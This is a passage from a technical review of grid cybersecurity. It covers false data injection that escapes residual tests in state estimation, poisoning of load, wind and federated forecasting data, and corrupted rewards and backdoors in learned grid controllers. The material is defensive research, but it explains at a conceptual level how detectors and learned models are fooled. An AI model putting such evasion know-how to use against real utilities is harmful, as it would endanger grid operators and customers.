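Ding and colleagues also compared least squares with least absolute value estimation on the 9-bus grid. They simulated 200 scenarios at each of five levels of contamination, with extra noise in up to 30% of the measurements. The absolute-value method's typical errors were about 12% lower for voltage magnitudes and 20% lower for angles. The difference was about as large with no contamination, where theory favours least squares, so something other than robustness must account for part of it.

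Rytir and colleagues tried a more ambitious method, based on Huber's contamination model, that selects which measurements to ignore while estimating the state. They tested it on standard grids with 14 to 57 buses, where each measurement had a 1% or 10% chance of being grossly wrong. With a 10% chance of gross error on the 57-bus grid, the sum of squared voltage errors averaged 89, compared with 1,682 for an ordinary solver.

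That is a nineteenfold improvement, but the estimate would still be useless in a control room. A total of 89 over 57 buses means a typical error of about 1.25 times the nominal voltage at each bus. The program also ran until its 12-hour time limit, while the ordinary solver took three minutes. The researchers set the share of measurements to discard to match the fault rate they had chosen, which a real operator would not know. They expect that tuning could make the method much faster. For now, the results show that searching for the best set of measurements to ignore takes a lot of computation, even on a small grid.

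### Errors that agree with the network's equations

All these methods look for readings that are inconsistent with the rest. They work well against ordinary faults because sensors that fail independently seldom produce errors that are consistent with each other.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that errors consistent with the network's equations escape residual tests, which engineers had long assumed would also stop deliberate tampering. According to *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, the result applied to estimators that use the DC model and to an attacker who knows how the network is configured. Robust estimators offer no general remedy, because they too discount only measurements that disagree with the others.

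The 2009 result shows that small residuals in this mathematical test do not prove that the estimate is correct. It does not address how easily anyone could obtain the necessary knowledge and access at a real utility.

This can also happen without an attacker. In one test by Rytir and colleagues, on a 118-bus grid with noise-free measurements, the ordinary solver matched the readings almost perfectly but returned voltages far from the true ones. Presumably more than one state fitted the measurements.

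### Protected meters, independent sensors and checks over time

A false but consistent set of readings looks normal, so the defender needs some information that the attacker cannot alter. One option is to secure certain meters and their communications. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of basic measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect attacks of the kind described in 2009. A basic set is one just large enough to determine the entire state.

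*Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) points out that a basic set has as many measurements as the state has unknowns, which could mean several hundred in a large system. Securing that many meters would take a long time, and if the utility did it in a random order, much of the grid could remain exposed until the work was nearly finished. The utility therefore needs to plan the order as well as the final selection. *Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (2011) offers fast algorithms for choosing which measurements to protect when an exact search would take too long.

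Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that most studies assume some meters can be made completely secure. In their model, whether an attacker can compromise a meter depends on how much the utility spends on defending it, and they look for the cheapest adequate defense plan. This is more realistic, but the utility has to estimate how much security its money buys at each meter, and good figures for that are hard to get.

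Utilities can also check part of the state with independent sensors. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) record voltages and currents many times a second and use GPS to synchronise their clocks, so they can measure phase angles directly. They are a useful check on SCADA data only if the utility also secures them and their communications.

Full coverage requires PMUs at a minimum of 32 locations on a 118-bus test grid and 512 on a 2,000-bus one, according to Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems*, also notes that many utilities still lack complete coverage. Partial coverage can still help. In simulations for *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Systems* (2023), a detector that took account of which sensors were secure had up to 30% higher detection probability at the same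 false-alarm rate.

Comparing new measurements with the grid's earlier state provides a further check. Ordinary state estimation treats each set of measurements separately, whereas a Kalman filter predicts the next state from the previous one and then combines the prediction with the new readings. A sudden departure from the prediction stands out even if the new readings agree with one another. *Adaptive Robust Unscented Kalman Filter for Dynamic State Estimation of Power System* (2025) describes a filter designed to handle outliers. In a test on a 30-bus grid, with power readings 15% too high at one moment and 15% too low at another, it outperformed five other filters by 24% to 62%. The test covered only brief, moderate errors. Real grids also change suddenly when a line trips or a generator shuts down, so any such check must balance false alarms against missed errors.

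### Learned state estimators

A neural network can learn to calculate the state directly from the measurements. Training may take days, but each estimate takes only milliseconds. Many recent designs are graph neural networks, which pass information between buses that are directly connected by a line.

Moshtagh and colleagues built a neural-network state estimator for grids with few phasor measurement units (PMUs). On a 118-bus grid with PMUs at just 11 buses, its average error was 0.018% for voltage magnitude and 0.027 degrees for angle. Least squares had errors of 0.270% and 0.143 degrees, even with PMUs at 32 buses. On a 2,000-bus grid, the neural network's errors were 0.093% and 0.064 degrees, and each estimate took 19 milliseconds. The neural network remained accurate when the researchers disconnected up to three lines on the smaller grid.

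Accuracy fell markedly, however, when the researchers corrupted between 10% and 50% of the inputs. They restored it with a statistical screen that compares each reading with the values expected from training and replaces outliers with the training average. The protection came from the screen rather than the network, and the screen's reliability depends on the training data, which define what is normal.

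Building the physical equations into a neural network may make it less sensitive to bad measurements. The estimator in *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) does this for local distribution grids. On a 70-bus grid, its estimates stayed close to the true voltages when the power readings at one bus were three times too high, an error that badly affected least squares. Its developers have not yet tested it with several gross errors at once, which is the harder case for every method described so far.

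Ding and colleagues placed a least-absolute-value problem inside the network, which also learns how much weight to give each measurement. They tested it on eight grids with 9 to 1,354 buses, adding extra noise to 15% of the measurements. On the largest grid, each estimate took 0.35 seconds, about a tenth of the conventional solver's time.

The network is less accurate than the paper's summary suggests. Its voltage estimates were worse than the conventional solver's on seven of the eight grids, and on the 300-bus grid its squared error was about 90 times as large. Its residuals were smaller on seven of the eight, which Ding and colleagues present as evidence that its estimates are closer to the true physical state. But when some measurements are false, the true state should not fit them closely, so very small residuals are a poor measure of whether the operator is getting the right voltages.

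Communication failures affected the same network more on the larger grid. When 15% of buses reported zeros on top of the extra noise, its squared error rose from 0.0008 to 0.0012 on the 57-bus grid and from 0.13 to 0.33 on the 300-bus grid.

It would help engineers to see which measurements influenced an estimate. *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (Yaniv, Golinski and Goebel, 2026) compares an interpretable design with a standard graph network on several distribution grids, with changing connections and different numbers of meters. The interpretable design was less accurate, but it showed that information from distant buses can improve the estimate.

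Learned estimators differ from the older methods mainly in their lack of guarantees. A statistician can prove how many bad readings the median withstands. Moshtagh and colleagues prove a limit on how far their network's output can move when lines open or close, but the proof does not cover bad readings. *Graph Machine Learning* (2026), a review of such models for power systems, names guarantees under bad data, wrong information about connections, and changed conditions as the main open challenge in learned state estimation. Until such guarantees exist, a utility has only test results to rely on, and these apply only to the kinds of error that the testers tried. A utility would be prudent to run a learned estimator alongside a conventional one and investigate when the two disagree.

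### When estimates become training data

Utilities store measurements and estimates in databases, and engineers later use those records to train forecasters, fault detectors and learned estimators. An undetected falsified measurement can therefore become poisoned training data and cause harm long after the meter reads correctly again.

A state estimate is in some ways a riskier record than a raw reading. It looks clean because the software has smoothed out the noise and made the values physically consistent. But one false measurement may have shifted the estimated voltages at several neighbouring buses, and nothing in those values shows where the error came from.

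Developers of learned estimators have two main ways to deal with this. Ding and colleagues suggest that operators who rely on stored SCADA data should first clean it with intensive bad-data processing and manual checks, which they have more time to do offline than in the control room. But if the cleaning relies on residual tests, it will miss the consistent errors those tests missed originally, and the model will treat them as correct answers.

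The alternative is to train on simulated data. Because SCADA records may contain errors, Moshtagh and colleagues used them only to learn how loads typically vary. They then drew random loads from that pattern and calculated the resulting voltages with a power-flow program. An isolated false record has little effect on a model trained this way, but a meter that reads too high for a year would still distort the load pattern. The simulated voltages are also correct only if the utility's description of its network is correct.

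Whichever approach a utility takes, it should store each estimate with the raw measurements, the residuals, the readings the software rejected and the pseudo-measurements it filled in. If a meter later proves to have been wrong, staff can then repeat the estimate without it and correct the training data. If the utility kept only the final estimates, staff could not tell which records the meter had affected.

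## Forecasts trained on corrupted records

Since 2018, researchers have measured how much false training records distort load forecasts. Most have used the same public data and nearly the same forecasting formula, so their results are easy to compare but cover few kinds of model.

### Fitting a load forecast

Much of this research relies on a regression model that the forecasting researcher Tao Hong proposed in 2010. It later served as the benchmark for the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2012. In outline, it is

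load = trend + hour + weekday + month + (hour × weekday) + f(T)

The trend allows for slow growth in demand. The calendar terms give each hour, weekday and month its own adjustment, and the combined term lets 8 a.m. on a Monday differ from 8 a.m. on a Sunday. The function f(T) contains the temperature, its square and its cube, because demand rises in both cold and hot weather, which a straight line cannot fit. The coefficients of f(T) also vary by hour and month. The full model has almost 300 coefficients, which a program normally chooses by least squares, as with the three-parameter forecaster described earlier.

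Most studies report the mean absolute percentage error:

MAPE = (100/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / yᵢ

If demand is 1,000 MW, a forecast of 1,050 MW counts as a 5% error, and so does a forecast of 950 MW.

A percentage error that ignores direction does not fully measure the harm from a bad forecast, because overestimating demand and underestimating it have different consequences. A utility that forecasts too much demand starts power stations it does not need, or buys electricity that it then has to resell, perhaps at a loss. Over several years, high forecasts can also lead it to build unnecessary lines and plants. A utility that forecasts too little has to buy the shortfall at short notice, when prices may be very high, and may have to disconnect customers if it cannot find enough.

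### The 2018 benchmark

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, compared four kinds of forecasting model trained on corrupted records. These were multiple linear regression, described above; support vector regression, which ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size; an artificial neural network; and fuzzy interaction regression, which uses ranges instead of exact coefficients. Hong called the paper the first to formally address cybersecurity in load forecasting.

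The researchers took load records from the 2012 competition and multiplied randomly chosen ones by random factors. Each of the four models then forecast a year of demand, using the actual weather so that errors in weather forecasts would not affect the comparison. Support vector regression held up best, closely followed by linear regression, and fuzzy regression did worst. None gave satisfactory forecasts once the corruption was large.

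In *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022) later used the same competition's data to test how corrupted records affect accuracy. They trained models on hourly records from 2005 and 2006 and forecast 2007. Linear regression had an average error of 5.2% with clean records, 7.0% when 40% of the records were 10% too low, and 24.6% when the same records were 60% too low. The corresponding errors for support vector regression were 6.3%, 8.5% and 16.0%. It was less accurate than linear regression until the corruption became severe, so a utility with mostly good data would gain nothing from switching to it.

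The corruption in these experiments was random and not tailored to the model. The results show how well forecasting models tolerate bad records, but probably overstate how well they would resist a capable attacker.

### Finding bad records before fitting

The most obvious defence is to remove or correct false records before training. Some detection methods look only at the data. Jiao, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, describe several, including one that uses Chebyshev's inequality:

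P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

For any distribution with a finite standard deviation, at most 4% of values can lie five or more standard deviations from the mean. A detector can use this bound to set upper and lower limits without assuming that loads follow a normal distribution.

Another test looks for sudden changes in load by calculating how much each hourly change differs from the one before. For loads of 1,000, 1,010 and 1,030 MW, the changes are 10 and 20 MW, a difference of 10 MW. If the middle reading were 1,500 MW, the changes would be +500 and −470 MW, a difference of 970 MW.

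Such tests work best on isolated errors, because neighbouring values in a long run of false records may agree with one another. *Descriptive Analytics Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting* (Yue, Hong and Wang, 2019) presents two methods for these longer sequences. The second, a hybrid version of the first, found more of the false records and raised far fewer false alarms. It can also run continuously as new data arrive.

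There is no fixed number of false records at which detection fails, because detection also depends on how unusual the records look. Yue, Hong and Wang warn that a coordinated attack by skilled adversaries can defeat existing methods for detecting outliers (values far from the rest). *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, also describes detection as very difficult when attackers leave the usual patterns in the data largely intact.

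Other detectors fit a forecasting model and flag records with large residuals. Early versions used a fixed threshold, and later ones updated it as new data came in. This approach can catch a reading that is normal for July but impossible for a mild night in April. But if the model was trained on corrupted records, the detector may accept false values and flag true ones.

### Fitting methods that tolerate bad records

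Robust regression avoids some of this difficulty by limiting the influence of records that fit badly, so nobody has to decide beforehand which ones are false. *Robust regression models for load forecasting* (Hong, 2018) presented three such models, developed with Luo and Fang. Two use iteratively reweighted least squares, which fits the model, reduces the weight of records with large residuals, and repeats until the coefficients settle. The third, L1 regression, is the least absolute value method from state estimation, and it performed best. Hong found no ready-made software that could fit it with hundreds of coefficients, so the team solved it as a linear program.

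The 2022 paper added a support vector method that gives each record a weight:

βᵢ = exp(−|γᵢ − γ| / m)

Here γᵢ is the size of the record's residual in an initial L1 fit, γ is the median of those sizes, and m is their median distance from γ. Suppose γ is 50 MW and m is 30 MW. A record with a residual of 65 MW gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a residual of 350 MW gets almost none. Oddly, a record that fits perfectly, with a residual of zero, gets a weight of only 0.19. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that some genuine records may receive low weights.

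To compare this method with the older ones, they changed a random share of the training records by random percentages, with an average increase of 50%. The table gives the average forecast error for the whole region over ten runs at each level of corruption.

| Share of records changed | Least squares | Reweighted least squares | L1 regression | Support vector | Weighted support vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
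| None | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| 40% | 17.4% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 22.7% | 10.4% | 6.0% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 27.4% | 21.9% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 5.8% |
| 70% | 32.5% | 29.2% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 9.6% |
| 80% | 37.2% | 35.3% | 31.2% | 28.7% | 19.3% |

If failure means an error above 10%, about twice the usual level, least squares fails by 40% corruption, reweighted least squares at 50%, L1 regression and the ordinary support vector method at 60%, and the weighted method at 80%. L1 regression loses almost no accuracy when the data are clean, so there is a good case for using it even where an attack seems unlikely.

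The share of corrupted records at which a method fails depends heavily on the kind of corruption. When the changed records were 75% too high on average, the weighted method failed with 60% of records changed. With 70% changed, its error rose from 9.6% to 28% when the changes varied less in size. Luo and colleagues explain that wider variation makes more of the false records too low, which partly offsets those that are too high. Methods that survive a majority of false records in such a test have benefited from this offset.

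Whether the false records are too high or too low also matters. Reweighted least squares did as well as L1 regression when 40% of the records were false and mostly too high. When the same share of records was 60% too low, reweighted least squares had an error of 23.9%, compared with 8.2% for L1 regression and 6.2% for the weighted method. Part of the reason may be that reweighting usually starts from an ordinary least-squares fit, which the false records have already distorted.

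Luo and colleagues conclude that the weighted method keeps the error under 10% even when 70% of the records are, on average, 30% too low or 50% too high. This was true for the region as a whole, but in a test with 70% of records altered, mostly downward, the error exceeded 10% in 8 of 18 ordinary load zones. L1 regression did better in two of them. On New England data, the weighted method's error was 4.9% for the whole area and between 5.1% and 11.8% for its eight zones.

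Robust fitting cannot correct an error that affects every record. When all records were wrong and averaged 15% too high, the five methods had errors between 11.3% and 12.8%.

Some methods also need a good estimate of how much of the data is corrupted. Jiao and colleagues modified Huber's method to reduce the weight of a fixed percentage of records, those with the largest residuals. With a suitable percentage, it was much more accurate than the classic version under heavy corruption, but a utility would not know the right percentage in advance. In *Robust regression for electricity demand forecasting against cyberattacks*, VandenHeuvel, Wu and Wang (2023) chose such settings from the data. Their adaptive method discards suspicious records before fitting, and they found that methods tuned to the data generally did much better than those with fixed settings.

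### Estimating the error in each record

A newer approach estimates how wrong each record is while it fits the forecast. Song and Wang (2025), in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection*, write the records as

y = Xw + e + z

where X contains the weather and calendar data, w the coefficients, e ordinary noise and z the gross errors. Most entries of z should be zero, because most records are presumably genuine. Ideally, a program would choose w and z to minimise

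½ Σ (yᵢ − xᵢw − zᵢ)² + δ × (number of non-zero zᵢ)

The number δ sets the penalty for declaring a record false. Mathematicians call the count of non-zero entries the ℓ₀ norm. It is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever an entry changes from zero. The usual substitute, the sum of the sizes of the errors, is easier to minimise but gives very large errors too much influence.

Song and Wang divide each estimated error by the record's residual r. The result is close to 1 for a gross error and 0 for a genuine record, so the sum approximates the count. At each step, the method sets

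z = 0 if |r| ≤ √δ
z = r − δ/r if |r| > √δ

With δ = 400, the threshold is 20 MW. A record with a residual of 10 MW keeps its full influence. For a residual of 500 MW, the method attributes 499.2 MW to a fault in the record, and only the remaining 0.8 MW influences the forecast. Above the threshold, a record's influence shrinks as its residual grows, whereas under a Huber estimator it would level off.

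In tests on artificial data, Song and Wang found that robust methods generally tolerated less corruption as the number of input variables increased. For load forecasting, they therefore first fit a simpler model with fewer combined variables, then use the result as a starting point for the full 285-variable model.

They trained this version on New England data from 2013 and 2014 and tested it on 2015. With clean records, its average error across ten load series was 4.1%, nearly the same as ordinary regression's. They then altered up to 80% of the records and report that the method made forecasts substantially more robust. They present those results as charts and don't state the share of altered records at which the method fails. The paper is an unfinished draft with a placeholder for its conclusion.

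The new method's speed is a clearer advantage. It avoids the linear programming that slows L1 regression and mainly multiplies matrices by vectors, which graphics processors do quickly. A utility that retrains many local forecasts every week might value the speed as much as the extra robustness.

### Heatwaves and other real extremes

Cleaning can also remove true records. VandenHeuvel and colleagues describe the main challenge as removing as many outliers as possible while keeping enough clean data to fit the model. Song and Wang discuss swamping, a related problem in which false records distort the initial fit so badly that genuine records look wrong and the program discards them.

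A rule that removed the highest 1% of loads from two years of hourly records could delete an entire five-day heatwave, which takes up only 120 of the 17,520 hours, or 0.7%. The model would then have no examples of the conditions in which a low forecast is most dangerous.

A rule based on residuals is safer because it accounts for temperature. The same high demand usually leaves a smaller residual at 38°C than at 20°C. The protection weakens in record heat, because a model trained on few such temperatures may forecast demand badly, and the rule may then treat accurate readings as errors. Methods that reduce the weight of suspect records have the same weakness as methods that delete them, but to a lesser degree.

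The size of this problem is uncertain because most published tests report an average over a full year, which can hide poor performance on a few hot days. Luo and colleagues list corruption of peak periods as a topic for further study. Meanwhile, a utility could check unusual readings against independent data before removing them, and compare its forecast errors on the hottest and coldest days with and without data cleaning.

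### Wind forecasts

Wind forecasts have a different weakness, because wind output depends on the weather and has no regular daily pattern to help identify false values. *Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and Wang, 2020) tested six models on data from the Global Energy Forecasting Competition 2014. Three models predicted a single value and three predicted a range of probabilities. Despite its title, the study concerns data poisoning, because the false values were in the training records.

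All six models became unreliable under very strong corruption. Among those that predicted a single value, support vector machines and neural networks were more robust than ordinary nonlinear regression. Among the probabilistic models, a method based on similar past situations was best. Its error score rose by 32%, from 4.19 with clean data to 5.53 when the corruption extended to all the data. The simplest probabilistic model was less sensitive to the corruption, with a rise of 27%, but it was still less accurate, with a final score of 6.12.

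False power readings harmed the forecasts much more than false weather data did. Corrupting all the wind-speed inputs raised the three probabilistic models' error scores by at most 2.6%. A wind-farm owner with a limited budget should therefore protect the power records first.

Zhang, Lin and Wang suggest that more training data may be the easiest remedy because it dilutes the false records. Their figures only partly support this. When all the data was corrupted, one model's error was 25.2 with six months of training data, 20.9 with ten and 20.8 with eighteen. The first four extra months helped, probably partly because the data covered more of the year, but the next eight made almost no difference.

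### Federated forecasting

In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends each participant a model to train on local records, then combines the results and sends back the new version. This is attractive for load forecasting because electricity records can reveal a household's habits and companies may not want to share customer data. But the server cannot inspect the records behind an update. If a participant's data or computer is compromised, its corrupted update can affect the model that every participant uses.

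The standard way to combine the results is a weighted average:

w = Σ nₖwₖ / Σ nₖ

where wₖ is participant k's version of the parameters and nₖ the number of records behind it. As with any average, a single participant can shift the result by any amount.

Suppose ten participants with equal amounts of data each estimate how many megawatts demand rises for each degree rise in temperature. Nine report 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, and the tenth reports a false value of 100. The average is 19, almost twice the honest participants' average of 10, while the median is 10. A trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 10.25.

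The median can withstand false values from just under half of the participants. A trimmed mean can withstand as many as it drops from each end. It keeps more of the information from honest participants than the median does, but someone has to decide how many bad participants to allow for.

Both methods work well when honest participants are similar, but utilities often differ. Suppose all ten are honest, but seven serve mild areas and report 10 while three serve hot areas with many air conditioners and report 30. The median is 10, so the shared model will forecast too little demand in the hot areas. Averaging the values after dropping one from each end gives 15, but dropping three from each end gives 10 again. Stronger protection against false updates can therefore exclude accurate updates from a minority of honest utilities.

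Differences among the utilities training a shared model make false updates harder to detect, because a false update may lie within the range of genuine ones. One solution is to group similar utilities and combine updates within each group, though small groups can tolerate fewer bad members. Another is to let each utility adjust the shared model to its own area and test it on local records before use. If the model is a neural network, taking the median of each parameter separately can produce a combination that no utility trained and that may not forecast well.

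### More local training and fewer rounds

In *Rethinking Federated Learning*, Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) tried to make federated forecasting more robust without replacing the average. The University of Glasgow led the study, with a co-author at Manchester Metropolitan University. The researchers divided about 66,500 hourly load records from one American region among ten simulated participants, which trained a small neural network. The attack was model poisoning, in which one participant sent corrupted parameters. The simulated attacker knew everything about the model and data.

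The researchers kept the total training at about 1,000 passes through each participant's records, but changed how often the server combined the results.

| Local passes per round | Shared rounds | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 8 | 125 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

Manzoor and colleagues give two explanations. With fewer rounds, the compromised participant has fewer chances to affect the shared model. Longer training on genuine local records also makes each participant's network forget some of what it received from the others. Forgetting is usually a drawback in neural networks, but here it helps. Fewer rounds also cut the data each participant exchanged with the server from 76,000 to 7,600 kilobytes.

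The fall in error from 92.3% to 4.3% is large but not a full recovery, since the error was 1.4% in a separate test without an attack. That test used 100 rounds with two local passes each, and the same setup under attack gave an error of 92.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where two local passes gave 68.1% even though five times as many rounds gave the attacker more opportunities. Someone should repeat the experiment before a utility relies on the exact figures.

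The participants also had records from the same region, so their unpoisoned updates were probably more alike than updates from separate utilities would be. When participants' data differ, long periods of local training can make their models diverge and the average less useful. The experiment did not compare the new schedule with a median or trimmed mean, so it does not show which protects better. A utility could combine the approaches, since the number of rounds and the method of averaging are separate choices.

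### False inputs to a trained forecaster

Studies of evasion and false data injection measure a different risk from data poisoning. In those attacks, the forecasting model has learned from good records and only its live inputs are false, so cleaning the training data does not prevent them.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that false inputs could push load forecasts up or down. In one simulation, the forecast was so low that the generators chosen to run could not meet actual demand, and some customers had to be deliberately disconnected (load shedding). *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on forecasts during recovery from a blackout, when a utility uses them to decide which areas it can safely reconnect.

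Defenders can prepare a model for attacks by including altered inputs in its training, a method called adversarial training. *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (2023) proposes this method for load forecasting. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) cites studies of solar and wind forecasting in which adversarial training improved robustness but made the forecasts less accurate.

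Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. They altered the inputs to a forecaster of German electricity prices, assuming an attacker with full knowledge of the model. When the changes were too small for a person to notice easily, the factories kept about 90% of their financial advantage over steady production. Larger changes could eliminate the profit. The loss depended on more than the size of the changes, because a wrong price forecast hurts a factory only if it leads to a worse production schedule.

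## Dispatch models, learned controllers and attack detectors

Demand forecasts feed into dispatch, the decision about how much each generator should produce. Researchers have trained neural networks to make that decision, to control small grids directly, and to detect electricity theft and false measurements. They have studied the effects of corrupted training data less in these models than in load forecasting models, but the results suggest that a model's design can limit the damage.

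### The cheapest schedule a grid can carry

Optimal power flow is the calculation that finds the cheapest generation that meets demand and respects the network's limits. It chooses each generator's output Pᵢ to minimise the total cost

Σ Cᵢ(Pᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the cost of running generator i. At every bus, generation minus demand has to equal the power that leaves along the lines. In the simplified DC form, which makes the same approximations as the DC model in state estimation, the flow between buses k and l is

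flow = (θₖ − θₗ) / X

where θ is the phase angle at each bus and X is a property of the line called reactance. Every generator, line and angle must also stay within its limits.

Suppose a town needs 250 MW. A distant power station can produce up to 300 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, and a local one up to 300 MW at $50. The line from the distant station can carry only 150 MW.

| Schedule | Distant station | Local station | Cost per hour | Within limits? |
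|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest feasible | 150 MW | 100 MW | $8,000 | Yes |
| Wasteful | 50 MW | 200 MW | $11,000 | Yes |
| Overloaded | 200 MW | 50 MW | $6,500 | No, the line carries 50 MW too much |
| Most expensive feasible | 0 MW | 250 MW | $12,500 | Yes |

The overloaded schedule costs less than the best feasible one, so cost alone is a poor test of a schedule.

Grid operators often solve this problem every 15 minutes. Conventional solvers improve an answer step by step, which is reliable but slow on a large grid, and variable renewable output gives operators less time. A neural network can do the slow work in advance. It trains on thousands of solved cases, or sometimes only hundreds, and learns to predict a generation schedule directly from the demand at each bus. However, an ordinary network does not inherently enforce line limits, so it may produce a schedule that the grid cannot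 carry.

### Three ways to handle the limits

*Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality of Neural Power System Optimizers* (Agah, Li and Mohammadi, 2025) compares three designs that address this problem.

The penalty method adds a penalty to the training error whenever a schedule breaks a limit. The network learns to avoid violations but can still produce them in service.

DC3, short for Deep Constraint Completion and Correction, uses a neural network to predict part of a schedule and calculates the rest from the power-balance equations. It then moves the result towards the permitted range in a fixed number of steps, ten in the original design. If the prediction is bad enough, the schedule may still break a limit after the last step.

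Every schedule LOOP-LC produces obeys the limits in its model of the grid. Its network picks a point in a box-shaped space, and a formula converts any point in that space into a schedule within those limits.

The researchers trained all three on 200 solved cases from a simulated 200-bus grid. They assumed an attacker who knew the dataset, had a rough idea of the network's architecture, and could change each demand value in the training data by up to 75%. They measured the optimality gap, which is the difference between the network's result and the true optimum, divided by the true optimum, and the feasibility gap, which is the distance from the network's schedule to the nearest schedule within the limits.

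| Design | Optimality gap, clean data | Optimality gap, poisoned data | Feasibility gap, clean data | Feasibility gap, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty method | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| DC3 | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| LOOP-LC | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

DC3 was closest to the optimum with clean data and furthest from it with poisoned data, so a utility that chose a design by its accuracy on clean test cases would have picked the one that poisoning harmed most. LOOP-LC stayed within the limits at every level of corruption the researchers tried, though its optimality gap almost tripled.

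Agah and colleagues think LOOP-LC stayed closer to the optimum because its training measures the error after the formula has made the schedule feasible, so the network learns to correct for that step. The limits probably helped too. In the town example, no feasible schedule costs more than $12,500, which is 56% above the optimum, so bad training data cannot push a model past that figure if it can only produce feasible schedules. The other two designs have no such maximum. An operator could calculate the maximum for a real grid by solving the same problem for the highest cost instead of the lowest.

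The extra protection increased computing time to about 0.07 seconds, from 0.0002 seconds with the penalty method. The difference hardly matters if the operator needs a new schedule every 15 minutes.

These results are best read as a near-worst case for one test grid. The researchers chose the 75% limit to show how much damage was possible, and a change that large in a town's recorded demand would probably stand out against meter records. They varied the size of the changes but not the share of records affected, so the results give no threshold share to compare with those for load forecasters. The training set was also small, at 200 cases. Li and Mohammadi helped develop LOOP-LC, which is a good reason for another group to repeat the comparison.

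### What hard constraints leave open

Constraints built into a model protect only against violations of the limits it was given. If the demand forecast is wrong, the schedule will balance supply against the wrong demand. If someone enters the wrong capacity for a line, a schedule can overload that line and still count as feasible.

Because the DC model is approximate, a schedule that satisfies it may still violate a voltage limit on the actual grid. Agah and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with the full equations for alternating current. Their version of the problem also leaves out the spare capacity that real operators must provide for the sudden loss of a generator or line.

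A feasible schedule can still be needlessly expensive. If an hour of dispatch costs the town $8,000, a cost optimality gap of 0.110 would add $880, compared with about $300 for the same model trained on clean data. The town would still have power, but customers would pay the extra cost until someone retrained the model.

Such a loss is harder to notice than a violation. Software can put any proposed schedule into the power-flow equations, reject it if it breaks a limit, and fall back on a conventional solver. With that check, the large violations from the penalty method and DC3 would mostly delay the operator. An overpriced but feasible schedule would pass, and a person approving it might see nothing odd. A utility could look for such errors by solving a random sample of past cases with a conventional solver overnight, when speed matters less, and comparing the costs.

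### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A reinforcement-learning controller has no solved cases to copy. It receives a score called a reward after each action it tries. Training looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A controller trained on wrong rewards or observations learns to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a voltage controller earns its highest reward when a sensor shows the nominal voltage. If that sensor reads 2% low during training, the controller will learn to hold the true voltage about 2% too high. Its training score will still look perfect because it is calculated from the same sensor's readings.

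*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn et al., 2022) studied an agent that sets electricity prices in a microgrid, a small local grid, for prosumers, who both use and produce electricity. Corrupted data from a small fraction of the microgrid's controllers significantly slowed the agent's learning, and larger changes to the data made it operate at a loss. The prosumers paid more for energy, used their batteries less and had higher peak demand, so poisoning a pricing model can increase the load on the grid even if the model doesn't directly control any equipment.

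The same study proposes a defence that finds and removes the training episodes with the most influence on the agent. This resembles removing outliers from load records and probably has the same drawback. A genuine episode from a rare cold spell might also have a large influence, and if it were removed, the agent would lose its only experience of those conditions.

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025), from a US national laboratory, simulates attacks on a controller that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a microgrid running on its own. The attacks included corrupted rewards and backdoors, along with false data during operation. Even subtle manipulation could significantly degrade control without triggering conventional monitoring. Large sensor errors left the controller unable to observe the grid, but operators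 could detect them more easily. Attacks on several channels at once caused temporary instability in voltage and frequency.

In *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*, Taher and Sarwat (2026) simulated a 14-bus microgrid in which several learned controllers cooperated to regulate six power sources. The controllers worked satisfactorily in normal conditions, but false measurements or altered commands during operation led to instability. Clean training data would not have prevented these failures, because a sound controller can still act on false data. A utility would need to protect training as well as operation, since a poisoned controller can misuse accurate data.

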